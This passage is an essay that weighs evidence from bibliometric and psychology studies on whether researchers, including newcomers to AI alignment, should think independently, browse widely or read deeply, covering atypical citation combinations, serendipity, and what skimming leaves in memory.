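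This explains Sotala's exceptions better than the age of a field does. A newcomer to philosophy may have less settled progress to catch up on than a newcomer to physics, despite philosophy's long literature. Parts of physics can also be open to newcomers for a while. A theoretical physicist who answered Sotala warned against string theory, which has thousands of very able theorists, but gave numerical relativity as an example of a good opportunity. Numerical relativity uses computers to solve Einstein's equations, and at one point the hardware and algorithms had finally become good enough while only a few groups were working on it.

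According to the answers, the value of thinking first also depends on the problem and the researcher's plans. It won't help much if the researcher doesn't understand the question or lacks data needed to answer it. It is safer when mistakes are easy to detect, as they often are in proofs and code. It is also more useful for someone who plans to spend years on a subject and so has more time to benefit from an original approach.

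Alignment meets these conditions only partly. Many of its problems have received little attention, which favours an independent attempt, though fewer are neglected as more people enter the field. Its broader proposals are hard to test, so someone working alone could stay wrong for a long time. Another respondent thought people on LessWrong sometimes think about a problem and then skip the reading, or give up when the reading is hard. They may then credit themselves with discoveries that outsiders already know.

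The choice is easier if the independent attempt is short. One researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum sometimes spends 15 to 60 minutes sketching a model of a topic before reading the literature. An hour is a small loss if the problem turns out to have a known solution, and the sketch gives the researcher something to compare with what they read. But an hour is far less than the months Hinton reportedly recommended, and may be too short to produce an original approach.

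### Where the views part

These researchers disagree on four points that evidence from outside alignment might help to settle.

1. The source of ideas. Wentworth and jem-mosig look for unusual combinations of knowledge, Casper recommends close study of one subfield, and Turner and MIRI start with sustained work on a question. If influential papers tend to combine distant sources, staying in one subfield looks less promising. That alone wouldn't vindicate skimming, because the authors of those papers may have known each source well.

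2. The value of chance exposure. A researcher who follows Rohin Shah's advice reads what a question leads to. Casper's daily paper from outside the usual reading is a small investment in finding something that no current question would have led to. How much time this deserves depends on how often such finds occur.

3. What a skim leaves behind. Nanda expects even summaries by language models to build into deeper knowledge over time, while Casper takes notes on every paper, partly as an aid to memory. The faster readers forget abstracts, the more such notes matter.

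4. Whether exposure anchors. Turner and the advocate of strategic ignorance fear that other people's ideas will limit their own, while Rohin Shah trusts critical reading to prevent most of the harm. If anchoring is strong and hard to resist, researchers should attempt a problem before skimming anything about it, and wide reading on the same problem could make matters worse. If it's weak, the main reason left for thinking first is that it helps people understand what they read afterwards.

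## Do influential papers combine unusual sources?

Authors cite the work they build on, so if new ideas often come from combining distant sources, reference lists should show it. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million research articles from 1950 to 2000 to find out how often papers cite sources that are rarely cited together, and whether those papers attract more citations.

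### How to score a pair of sources

Uzzi and colleagues took every possible pair of references in a paper's reference list and noted which two journals the pair came from, treating a journal as a rough label for an area of knowledge. One of their examples, a 1980 chemistry paper on compounds from cannabis, cites 11 articles, which make 55 pairs. Six of those pairs join the journals Tetrahedron and Experientia. The researchers did this for every article in Web of Science, a large citation index, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred in each year.

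A raw count can mislead, because two much-cited journals will often appear together by accident. To allow for this, the researchers made ten randomised copies of the whole network of 302 million citations. In each copy, they swapped the targets of citations at random, but only among citations made in the same year to papers of the same age. Every paper kept its real number of references and its real number of citations, but its references no longer had anything to do with its subject. The average count across the ten copies is the expected count for a pair of journals, and the spread across the copies gives a standard deviation. The score is then:

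z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose two journals appear together 30 times in a year, compared with an average of 50 times in the randomised copies and a standard deviation of 8. Then z = (30 − 50) / 8 = −2.5. The score is negative, so the pair is atypical, meaning that authors cite the two journals together less often than chance would predict. A pair with a positive score is conventional.

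The correction sharply separates journal pairs with similar raw counts. In 1980, Tetrahedron appeared with Experientia 454 times, compared with an expected 256, which makes the pair conventional (z = 21.55). The Journal of the American Chemical Society appeared with Life Sciences 469 times, compared with an expected 3,147, which makes that pair very unusual.

Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper's distribution of scores with two numbers. The median shows how conventional most of the paper's combinations are. The 10th percentile shows whether a minority are unusual. If it is below zero, about a tenth or more of the paper's pairs are atypical. A single average would hide a few unusual combinations in a mostly conventional paper.

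One distant source can produce that minority. If one of a paper's 20 references forms an atypical pair with each of the others, then 19 of the paper's 190 pairs, or a tenth, are atypical.

### Mostly conventional papers with a few odd pairs

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper's conventionality high if its median was in the upper half of all papers' medians, and its "tail novelty" high if its 10th percentile was below zero. They defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% for citations over the eight years after publication. The results for the 1990s were:

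| Median conventionality | Tail novelty | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6.7% | 9.11 |
| High | Low | 44% | 5.82 |
| Low | High | 26% | 5.33 |
| Low | Low | 23% | 2.05 |

Papers that were highly conventional and also had an unusual tail were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to become hits. The two features seem about equally useful. Among highly conventional papers, those with an unusual tail had 1.6 times the hit rate of those without one. Among papers with an unusual tail, the highly conventional ones had 1.7 times the hit rate of the others.

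However, the best group is small, so it produced only about 12% of all hits. About half of all hits came from conventional papers with no unusual tail, so influential work doesn't require citing unusual combinations. Even in the best group, more than 90% of papers missed the top 5%.

Most papers with "low" conventionality were still quite conventional. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median z above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. The hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. The mixed group had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of the 243 fields. The overall pattern held in earlier decades and under stricter and looser definitions of a hit.

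Citing across disciplines doesn't guarantee an atypical pair. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines had negative z-scores. The database puts Human Genetics and Nucleic Acids Research in different disciplines, yet the pair has a z-score of 3,386. The New England Journal of Medicine and Brain Research have a z-score of −121. A researcher who reads across two disciplines that are often cited together will find plenty of useful work, but the combination won't be unusual.

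*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (2015) also linked unusual combinations to citations. According to a summary in *International Research Collaboration* (2018), it covered 9.2 million interdisciplinary articles, and those with statistically rare journal pairs attracted the most citations in relative terms. Earlier evidence was less favourable to breadth. For example, interdisciplinary research programmes in Dutch physics had less impact than programmes at the core of physics, though the gap was smaller on relative measures.

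### Late recognition

Eight years may be too short to judge the most unusual papers. *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) compares atypicality with "disruption", a measure of whether later authors treat a paper as a new starting point. By this measure, a paper has displaced the work it built on if later authors cite it without citing its references, and has extended that work if they cite both.

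A paper's disruption score is the number of later papers that cite it but not its references, minus the number that cite both, all divided by the number that cite either. If 60 papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4.

Lin and colleagues contrast two Nobel-winning discoveries. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA drew on journals as far apart as the Journal of Geophysical Research and the Journal of Chemical Physics, and has a disruption score of 0.96. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA relied on conventional biology sources and has a score of −0.47. Baltimore shared a Nobel Prize five years after his paper, while Watson and Crick shared one nine years after theirs.

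In Lin and colleagues' study, 61% of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional ones. Disruptive papers often took ten years or longer to reach a stable score, and atypical papers were more likely to receive a late burst of citations. This suggests that Uzzi and colleagues' eight-year count underrates some atypical papers.

These tendencies are weak. The correlation between conventionality and disruption is −0.05, so conventionality accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in disruption. Part of that correlation could come from how the disruption score is calculated. When a paper's references are scattered across distant fields, later authors in any one field have less reason to cite them, which can raise the paper's score even if it hasn't displaced earlier work.

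An unusual combination of sources can also become less unusual over time. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, *The Strength of Weak Ties*, cited both mathematical biophysics and sociology. Lin and colleagues note that this combination was much more novel then than now, partly because the paper was so successful.

### Outsiders from distant fields

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) replaced random shuffling with a model that predicts which combinations researchers will publish next. The model learns from earlier papers which topics and journals are close to each other and which are popular. The lower the probability the model gave a paper's combination, the more surprising the paper is. Shi and Evans scored a paper's keywords and cited journals separately, using nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000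 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 10% for citations among papers from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising on both measures were hits.

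Shi and Evans then asked who writes such papers. They compared researchers with unusually varied careers, teams with an unusual mix of backgrounds, and "expeditions", in which researchers publish for an audience far from their own field. All three were associated with a higher chance of a hit, and the association was strongest for expeditions. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits.

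This fits Wentworth's advice to use knowledge that the rest of a field lacks. But these outsiders had already published elsewhere, so they presumably knew at least one subject well and hadn't just skimmed a little of everything.

The data include only papers that passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, only outsiders' unusually good papers get published, and the success rate of all their attempts will be lower than the rate in the data. Nobel-winning papers have surprising keywords, but the journals they cite are less surprising than the average paper's. Shi and Evans attribute this to prize committees, which tend to undervalue work that crosses disciplines. Another possible explanation is that surprising sources help a paper reach a wide audience more than they help researchers make a fundamental discovery.

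### What the z-score measures

Uzzi and colleagues randomised their citation networks without regard to subject. A reference in a quantum physics paper is as likely to swap places with one in an entomology paper as with one in another quantum physics paper, provided the dates match. Physicists hardly ever cite entomology, so almost any two physics journals will appear together far more often in the real network than in the shuffled copies. This helps explain why the typical paper has a median z near 100. A positive score shows that authors cite with some regard to subject, which is very weak grounds for calling a combination conventional.

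The size of z also depends on the size of the journals. If random counts vary by roughly their square root, a pair with 100 observed appearances and 50 expected has a z of about 7. A pair with 6,000 observed and 3,000 expected has a z of about 55, although both pairs occur at twice the expected rate. A paper can therefore get a high median partly by citing large journals in busy fields, where papers may attract more citations anyway. Uzzi and colleagues found the same pattern within individual fields, which reduces this problem, but journals within a field also differ in size.

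In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested the measure on 230,854 physics articles, including a comparison with papers related to Nobel Prizes and other milestones. They concluded that atypicality overlaps with interdisciplinarity, and recommended reassessing policy evidence that relies on such measures. That overlap is compatible with Uzzi and colleagues' finding that most interdisciplinary pairs are conventional, because the unusual pairs can still come mainly from different disciplines.

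### Where new topics come from

The main results favoring breadth all depend on later citations. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) separated an idea's novelty from its citation count and found that the two had different sources.

Kaplan and Vakili studied 2,826 US patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, two related forms of carbon. They used a statistical method called topic modelling to sort the words in the patents' abstracts into 100 topics, such as batteries or reinforced golf balls, and three nanotechnology experts labelled the topics. They counted a patent as starting a topic if it gave the topic substantial weight within a year of the topic's first appearance, and found 189 such patents.

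To measure how widely inventors had searched, Kaplan and Vakili looked at the earlier patents that each patent cited. They measured the distance between those patents in the official classification system and counted how many different classes they came from. As in previous research, patents that drew on more distant technologies received more citations. But patents that started new topics had drawn on a narrower and more closely related set of technologies. Kaplan and Vakili argue that this is because people need to know a subject deeply to notice its anomalies and see which assumptions to break. jem-mosig makes much the same point in an account of Maxwell's correction.

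Patents that started topics were also more likely to be highly cited. With other factors held at their averages, the probability of reaching the top 5% by citations was 7.2% for these patents and 2.4% for others. Wide search was directly linked to more citations, but it also made a patent less likely to start a topic, which indirectly linked it to fewer. The two links roughly cancelled out. Only 20 of the 189 topic-starting patents were among the most cited, so a study of only highly cited patents would have missed the other 169.

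This evidence comes from one area of technology, and a new topic in the abstracts is only a proxy for a new idea. The list of earlier patents is also an imperfect measure of search, because inventors, their agents and patent examiners all contribute to it, so an inventor may never have seen some of the sources.

### Specialists and the speed of a field

Soviet mathematicians had done important work that their government largely kept from the outside world. When the Soviet Union collapsed, this work became available all at once, and some subfields gained much more from it than others. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili used this sudden change to compare specialists with generalists among 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000.

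They defined specialists as people who had published in only one of 33 subfields during the 1980s, and generalists as the 10% whose papers were spread most widely across subfields. The main outcome was the number of papers each person published, weighted by citations.

In the slower-moving subfields, specialists' output after the collapse was about 22% lower than generalists', after allowing for their earlier performance. In the subfields that received the most new knowledge, it was roughly 43% higher. The ratio of specialists' output to generalists' was therefore about 83% higher in the fast subfields than in the slow ones. Much of this difference came from generalists, whose output was 37% lower in the fast subfields than in the slow ones, while specialists' output was 16% higher.

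Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists could absorb the new results more quickly and see which gaps they filled. In slow subfields, specialists had already tried many promising combinations, so ideas from elsewhere were more valuable. Specialists in fast subfields also gained collaborators, which may have added to their advantage. The study's findings held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain them.

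Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help. He learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. He found this unfamiliar work by asking about a problem he already understood well.

The study covers only theoretical mathematics, so even its generalists moved between fairly close subjects. It also classifies people by what they published, so someone who read widely but wrote about one subfield would count as a specialist.

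### The pivot penalty

Hill and co-authors reported a related drawback of breadth in Nature in 2025. They found that the further a researcher's new work departed from their earlier work, the less impact it had, an effect they call the "pivot penalty".

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises this research for its data and broad scope but suggests the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as other possible explanations. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields and calls for more attention to the benefits of pivoting. The concern about timing is plausible because Lin and colleagues found that unusual work tends to gain recognition late.

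The penalty is compatible with the success of Shi and Evans's expeditions because the two studies measure different kinds of movement. A statistician who applies a familiar method to a medical problem and publishes in a medical journal reaches a distant audience, but may still be using much of the same knowledge. Someone who leaves statistics to start again in medicine gives up more of that advantage. The penalty is also compatible with Uzzi and colleagues' results, since a researcher can borrow from one distant source without leaving their own subject.

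The penalty applies to publishing in a new area, so it isn't direct evidence against reading about one. But it suggests that a researcher who finds a promising idea through wide reading will often do better to apply it to a familiar subject than to move to an unfamiliar one.

### From citing to reading

All these studies are hard to use as advice about reading, because a reference list doesn't record what researchers read. They leave out most of what they read, and can cite papers they have barely looked at. A reference looks the same whether the researcher citing it skimmed the abstract or spent a week reconstructing the proof. If Hastings had published the image-conversion work, its reference list could have shown CycleGAN and the 2018 training paper side by side, with no sign that Hastings had skimmed one and replicated the other.

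Authors also choose references to suit their audience. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite sources close to the publishing journal about 500% more intensively than distant ones, probably in part to seem relevant to reviewers. Uzzi and colleagues note that Isaac Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. Conventional references may therefore be included partly to satisfy readers, and some papers may owe more to distant sources than their reference lists suggest.

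A reference list doesn't show the order of events either. An author may have come across a distant paper by chance and seen a use for it, as advocates of scanning hope, or had a problem first and gone looking for a solution, as Rohin Shah recommends. Both can produce the same atypical pair of references.

A paper can draw on a wide range of sources even if none of its authors reads widely. A geneticist and a statistician, for example, can each contribute references from their own field. Uzzi and colleagues found high tail novelty in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with about 36% of solo papers. Teamwork is only part of the explanation, because many solo papers had high tail novelty too, and it was associated with more hits for solo authors as well as teams. Still, finding the right colleague may be a faster way to get breadth than months of reading.

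Citations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's value. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) lists originality and practical relevance among the qualities that citations don't fully capture. Kaplan and Vakili point out that an invention combining several areas may simply reach more people who could cite it. A paper on statistics and genetics can attract citations from both fields even if its idea is no better than a statistics paper's.

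Finally, published papers contain little information about combinations that failed. A researcher deciding how to spend the next ten hours needs to know how many distant sources people looked at for each one that proved useful, and none of these studies includes that figure.

The evidence still supports some breadth. Papers that add a few unusual combinations of sources to a largely conventional base are more likely to be highly cited. This holds in most fields and for both solo authors and teams. Researchers who know a subject well therefore have a reason to look outside it sometimes, especially if it is moving slowly. In a fast-moving subject, or when the aim is to start a new topic, the studies of mathematicians and patents support knowing one area deeply. A researcher could find the one distant reference in a list of 20 by skimming, but would still need to understand it well enough to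 use it.

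## Does chance exposure to unfamiliar papers help?

Readers can't tell from an unusual pair of references whether the author searched for the second source or found it by chance. Advocates of scanning mostly hope for serendipity, researchers' term for a useful discovery prompted by information the finder was not looking for.

### Kinds of lucky find

The sociologist Robert Merton collected stories of serendipity for decades. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, used Merton's archive to compile 118 examples and sorted them by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and which problem the discovery solved.

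| What the researcher was doing | What the discovery solved | Yaqub's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on a problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
| Working on a problem | A different problem | Walpolian | Buchner was extracting proteins for immunisation and found that yeast extract could ferment sugar without whole cells |
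| Exploring with no particular problem | A problem that already existed | Bushian | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led to saccharin |
| Exploring with no particular problem | A problem that came up later | Stephanian | Benedictus dropped a flask that broke without scattering, and later used the idea for safety glass |

A researcher who reads only to answer questions can still have Mertonian luck, because a search often turns up an answer in an unexpected place. They may also come across a new problem on the way, as Buchner did. The last two rows are the main justification for scanning with no question in mind. Hastings used CycleGAN five years after skimming the paper, which is close to the Stephanian type.

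Most of the famous examples of chance discovery are poor models for reading because they involve spills, contaminated dishes and equipment left on by mistake. Merton suspected that many were exaggerated or legendary. Unexpected links between papers can also come from deliberate work. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson searched two medical databases and found that separate bodies of research on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome, which narrows the arteries supplying the skin, complemented each other. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and later research supported the idea, according to *Serendipity in the Sciences* (McCay-Peet and Wells, 2017).

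### How often scientists credit luck

The best-known estimate comes from Juan Miguel Campanario, who in 1996 examined 205 commentaries that scientists had written about their own highly cited papers for the series Citation Classics. Seventeen, or 8.3%, mentioned chance or luck in the research. That figure includes laboratory accidents as well as lucky reading, so the share that began with an unexpected paper must be smaller, unless many scientists left luck out of their commentaries.

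Published papers may understate the role of luck in research. McCay-Peet and Wells explain that scientists have often been reluctant to credit luck because it seems to diminish the skill involved. Their example is Lewis Thomas, who injected rabbits with papain, a plant enzyme, and saw their ears flop. Following this up led to a discovery about cartilage. In his 1956 paper, Thomas says only that he gave the injections "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion", so someone counting lucky discoveries from published papers would miss this one. An author may also forget, or never have noticed, that an idea started with something they came across by accident.

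Other biases push the figure up. *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2017) argues that people can call an event serendipitous only after it has led to something valuable, and that in hindsight they tend to compress a long process into one magic moment. People remember Fleming's mouldy dish, for example, although penicillin needed years of further work and several more accidents. The Citation Classics commentaries were written in hindsight about successful papers, and a lucky accident is a good story to include in one.

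In a survey of 237 older adults associated with a US university, 59% believed that serendipity had influenced their careers. This is compatible with Campanario's 8.3%, since a whole career offers many more chances for luck than one paper.

Even a perfect count of this kind would, like the citation studies, leave out the encounters that led nowhere. Another scientist, Aaron Kellner, saw the same floppy ears as Thomas at about the same time and found them interesting, but didn't pursue them far enough to make the discovery. Copeland notes that cases like Kellner's rarely get into print.

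### When libraries moved their journals

A change in library rules in the early 1980s let researchers study chance exposure without relying on anyone's memory. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to scientists' work when North American university libraries moved some of their journals.

Under the old cataloguing rules, libraries shelved most journals alphabetically by title, but filed those with an organisation's name in the title under the organisation. The Journal of the American Medical Association therefore stood among the As, near the American Midland Naturalist. A new edition of the rules, AACR2, dropped this exception, and the journal moved to the Js, near the Journal of the American Mathematical Society. Nahm and colleagues found that 601 of 9,750 English-language journals had to move.

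Scientists still went to the shelves to find papers, so a doctor fetching a familiar journal now walked past different journals. Alphabetical order has almost nothing to do with subject or quality, so these were close to a random sample. Nahm and colleagues checked that the move affected what people used. Scientists who had cited a moved journal in 1977 were less likely by 1983 to cite the journals beside its old position, and more likely to cite those beside its new one. Both changes were largest for the closest journals on the shelf.

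Libraries adopted the rules between 1979 and 1989, and this allows a comparison called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at universities that had moved their journals) − (change over the same period at universities that had not)

Suppose the share of papers citing an unfamiliar journal rises by four percentage points at the first group of universities and by three at the second. The estimated effect is one point, because a rise of three points would probably have happened anyway. Nahm and colleagues applied this method to 2,398,026 papers published between 1978 and 1997 by 523,511 scientists at 115 universities. They then asked whether the effect differed between kinds of scientist.

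Nahm and colleagues were trying to settle an old argument about Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours only the prepared mind. Some scholars think a prepared mind is an open one, and others think it is one with deep experience of a subject. The researchers measured openness as the share of a scientist's past citations that went outside the field they cited most, and depth of experience as the share of the scientist's past papers published in their main field.

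They measured innovativeness with the same kind of disruption score as Lin and colleagues, counting papers with positive scores as disruptive and those with negative scores as consolidating.

The table shows how the gap between scientists at the two ends of each scale changed after the journals moved.

| Outcome | Most open, compared with least open | Deepest experience, compared with shallowest |
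|---|---|---|
| Citing a journal that had moved | 6.34% more likely | No clear difference |
| Citing a journal new to the scientist | 3.15% more likely | 2.31% less likely |
| Citing a journal the scientist had cited before | 6.93% less likely | 2.64% more likely |
| Average age of the works cited | 5.34% lower | No clear difference |
| Publishing a disruptive paper | 8.01% more likely | No clear difference |
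| Publishing a consolidating paper | 4.07% less likely | 2.52% more likely |

After the move, open scientists cited newer and less familiar work, and their papers became more disruptive. Scientists with deep experience relied more on journals they already knew, and their chance of publishing a disruptive paper hardly changed. Nahm and colleagues suggest that these scientists fell back on material they had already retrieved because the move had made journals slightly harder to find. The abstract also describes this group as citing older work, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change (p = 0.397).

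The effects are small. These percentages are relative and compare scientists at opposite ends of the openness scale. Since roughly 39% of all papers were disruptive, the 8.01% is about three percentage points. Two scientists a more typical distance apart, one standard deviation of openness, differ by about 0.8 points. Moving the journals had no detectable effect on innovativeness averaged over all scientists, so part of the gap may come from the least open scientists doing worse rather than the most open doing better.

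### How firm the result is

The comparison between universities is weaker than it appears. Nahm and colleagues found exact adoption dates for fewer than half of the libraries and assumed 1981 for the rest, so 101 of the 115 universities in their data moved their journals that year. The results were similar when they used only the libraries with known dates, but most of those had also switched in 1981. Because so few universities switched in other years, the contrast between open and less open scientists depends heavily on comparing the years before and after 1981. If electronic databases, for instance, helped open scientists more than others during the 1980s and 1990s, that could look like an effect of the shelves.

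Nahm and colleagues also repeated the analysis with one observation per scientist per year, so that prolific authors counted for less. Open scientists still cited more unfamiliar journals and published more disruptive papers, but they were no longer clearly more likely to cite the journals that had moved. Deep experience was now linked to citing familiar journals less, the reverse of the original result. The finding about openness is therefore better supported than the finding that experienced scientists fall back on familiar journals.

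The disruption score may exaggerate even the firmer result, because scattered references can raise it. If open scientists cited unrelated journals, their scores could have risen without any improvement in their ideas.

The study is also a poor test of deep reading, because it measures depth by how concentrated a scientist's papers are in one field. A scientist with three papers, all in one field, gets the maximum score, while one with 60 papers in that field and 40 elsewhere scores much lower. Scientists with high depth scores tended to have published fewer papers. The analysis adjusts for the number of papers, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understood a subject.

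Depth and openness were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.665), so their effects are hard to separate. Still, in about 27% of the yearly records, the scientist was above the median on both. This usually means someone who publishes in one field and cites several, and who might therefore borrow a distant idea for a familiar problem. The model adds separate effects for openness and depth, so it can't show whether having both brings an extra benefit.

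### A trait or a habit?

The study suggests that unfamiliar journals were more useful to scientists who already drew on several fields. But the library rules changed only which journals scientists walked past, not how open they were. The measure of openness came from years of earlier citations, and it probably reflects a person's field, training, colleagues and temperament. The study therefore doesn't show that a narrow reader who started skimming widely would get the same benefit, and the absence of an average effect is a reason for doubt.

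Nahm and colleagues also used career length as a measure of openness, reasoning that younger scientists have fewer commitments. After the journals moved, younger scientists became slightly more likely to publish disruptive papers, with a 20-year difference in career length corresponding to about 0.6 percentage points. Newcomers therefore have little reason to expect much more from browsing than senior researchers get.

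Browsing the shelves also took less time. A scientist fetching a journal could glance at the ones beside it in seconds, whereas the hypothetical reader of 100 abstracts a month spends more than three hours on them. A scientist who noticed a journal could then take it down and read a whole article.

The closest modern equivalent is probably a list that ignores the reader's interests, such as Casper's daily check of new titles or Wentworth's five years of Nature. Nahm and colleagues expect openness to matter even more now that search engines and recommendation systems show scientists so much material they didn't seek. They may be right, but those systems rank papers by predicted relevance or popularity, so the papers they show are much less random than those on an alphabetical shelf.

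For someone who already borrows from several fields, a little low-effort browsing seems worth trying. The library study is much weaker evidence for setting aside hours to browse.

### Arranged encounters between scientists

McCay-Peet and Wells describe a sample of 50 stories of serendipity from the Citation Classics commentaries, in which the most common pattern was an exchange between the scientist and someone else. Experimenters can arrange meetings, unlike most lucky encounters.

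Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, randomly assigned scientists to rooms at a 2012 symposium on medical imaging. The scientists came from different disciplines and were interested in applying for a grant. Electronic badges recorded who interacted face to face, and the researchers followed the publications of 15,817 pairs of scientists for six years. Because room assignments were random, the comparison between pairs who shared a room and those who didn't doesn't depend on which scientists would have sought each other out.

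The benefits depended on how much the two people already had in common. Lane and colleagues measured what they learned from each other by tracking the standard subject keywords attached to biomedical papers. Meeting doubled the transfer of keywords between scientists whose interests overlapped moderately, but had little effect on pairs with very similar or very different interests. Pairs with some common interests later wrote 1.2 more papers together, while those from the same field wrote 0.98 fewer.

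Scientists from the same field who had met also cited each other less than pairs from more distant fields who hadn't met, by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.7. Lane and colleagues see this as a sign of competition. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of meeting from the effect of how close the scientists' fields were.

This is stronger causal evidence than the library study provides, but it concerns meeting people rather than reading papers. Unlike an abstract, a colleague can answer questions, correct a misunderstanding or offer to run an experiment. The participants had also all come to discuss imaging, so even the most dissimilar pairs had something in common. If the pattern carries over to papers, readers will probably gain more from work that shares a method or a problem with their own than from papers picked at random.

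## What skimming leaves in memory, and whether others' ideas limit your own

Someone who skims a paper and closes it has only a memory, or perhaps a note, to go back to, whereas a colleague can explain an idea again next month.

### Reading faster and reading less

People can get through more papers by reading the same words faster or by reading fewer words. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on speed reading, describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Readers are unlikely to double or triple their pace, from about 250 words a minute to 500 or 750, and still understand a text as well as before. Skimming works when moderate comprehension is enough. Otherwise, the way to read faster is to read a lot and build up vocabulary, because reading speed depends on skill with language.

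This trade-off hardly affects someone who reads only abstracts. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word abstract takes 48 seconds, so a reader who spends two minutes on it has more than a minute to think. The reader saves time by skipping the rest of the paper. In a first pass, however, the reader has to choose which parts of a long text to look at, and may choose badly.

### Five minutes with a long article

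Early experiments suggested that skimmers choose what to read no better than chance. In 1982, Michael Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, and found that faster reading harmed memory for important and unimportant points about equally. In *Text Skimming* (2009), Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts gave readers little to choose between, so they used two Scientific American articles of just over 3,000 words, each split into 11 pages with headings.

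Thirty-two students read both articles, with just over five minutes for each. They could move freely through one article, but finishing it would have meant reading 600 words a minute. For the other, they saw only the first or second half and read it in order at their normal speed. The experiment therefore compares skimming a whole article with reading half of one properly when time is short.

The students then judged whether 54 statements were true or false according to the article. Duggan and Payne scored their answers with a standard measure of how well people tell true statements from false ones:

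d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and someone who accepts 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones scores about 2. The average scores were:

| Type of statement | Skimmed the whole article | Read half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Important points | 1.67 | 1.13 |
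| Unimportant details | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Inferences from the text | 1.38 | 1.21 |

Skimmers correctly accepted 83% of the true statements about the article's important points, compared with 67% for those who read half the article. That difference was statistically reliable, but skimming had no statistically reliable advantage on details or inferences.

Skimmers were also more likely to answer "true" whether or not a statement was correct. They accepted 40% of the false statements about details, compared with 32% in the other condition. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may have felt they understood more than they did. A researcher who half-remembers a result from a skim should therefore look it up before relying on it.

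In a second experiment, the comparison group read the first or second half of every paragraph, and the advantage of skimming disappeared. Much of the benefit in the first experiment therefore seems to come from spreading attention over the whole article. Eye-tracking showed that skimmers spent more time on the beginnings of paragraphs, pages and the article. Duggan and Payne think the skimmers were "satisficing", meaning they read a paragraph until it stopped yielding enough new information, then jumped to the next. Duggan and Payne's *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of the same eye movements, found that readers did direct their attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result.

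Whether skimming helped also depended on the layout of the text. Skimming gave no advantage when students could move only up and down a menu of pages, but it helped again when neighbouring pages had links between them.

Spending five minutes on a 3,000-word article is close to Keshav's first pass, so the experiments support using a first pass to get a paper's main points. They don't show how much readers would remember later, because the students took the test as soon as they finished reading. Hastings, by contrast, used the idea behind CycleGAN five years after skimming the paper.

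### Remembering where to look

Advocates of scanning can reply that they need to remember only that a paper exists, not what it says. Duggan and Payne tested something similar in their first experiment, when they showed the students 12 sentences from the article and asked which of the 11 pages each came from. Skimmers chose correctly for 22% of important sentences and 26% of unimportant ones. After reading only half the article, students got 23% and 29%.

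Random guessing would give 9%, but students could have worked out some answers from the page headings, which were on the screen. Skimmers had opened about nine pages, compared with about five in the other condition, but had no better idea of where things were.

This is only weak evidence against the pointer defence. A researcher needs to remember that some paper deals with a certain problem, which is easier than remembering where on a page a sentence appeared. They can also keep the pointer in notes, as Casper does.

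The harder part is thinking of the paper, or of searching the notes, when a suitable problem comes up. Dunbar points out in *How scientists think* that people in psychology experiments have great difficulty looking beyond their current problem for an analogy. Hastings found one, perhaps because CycleGAN's purpose was easy to describe. Someone who remembered only the paper's striking pictures of zebras might never have made the connection. A skimmer who writes one line about each promising paper should probably record what kind of problem it solves.

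### Reading a model's summary instead

A language model can shorten the skim further by summarizing several sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared these summaries with ordinary web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, the first experiment had 1,104 participants and concerned advice on planting a vegetable garden.

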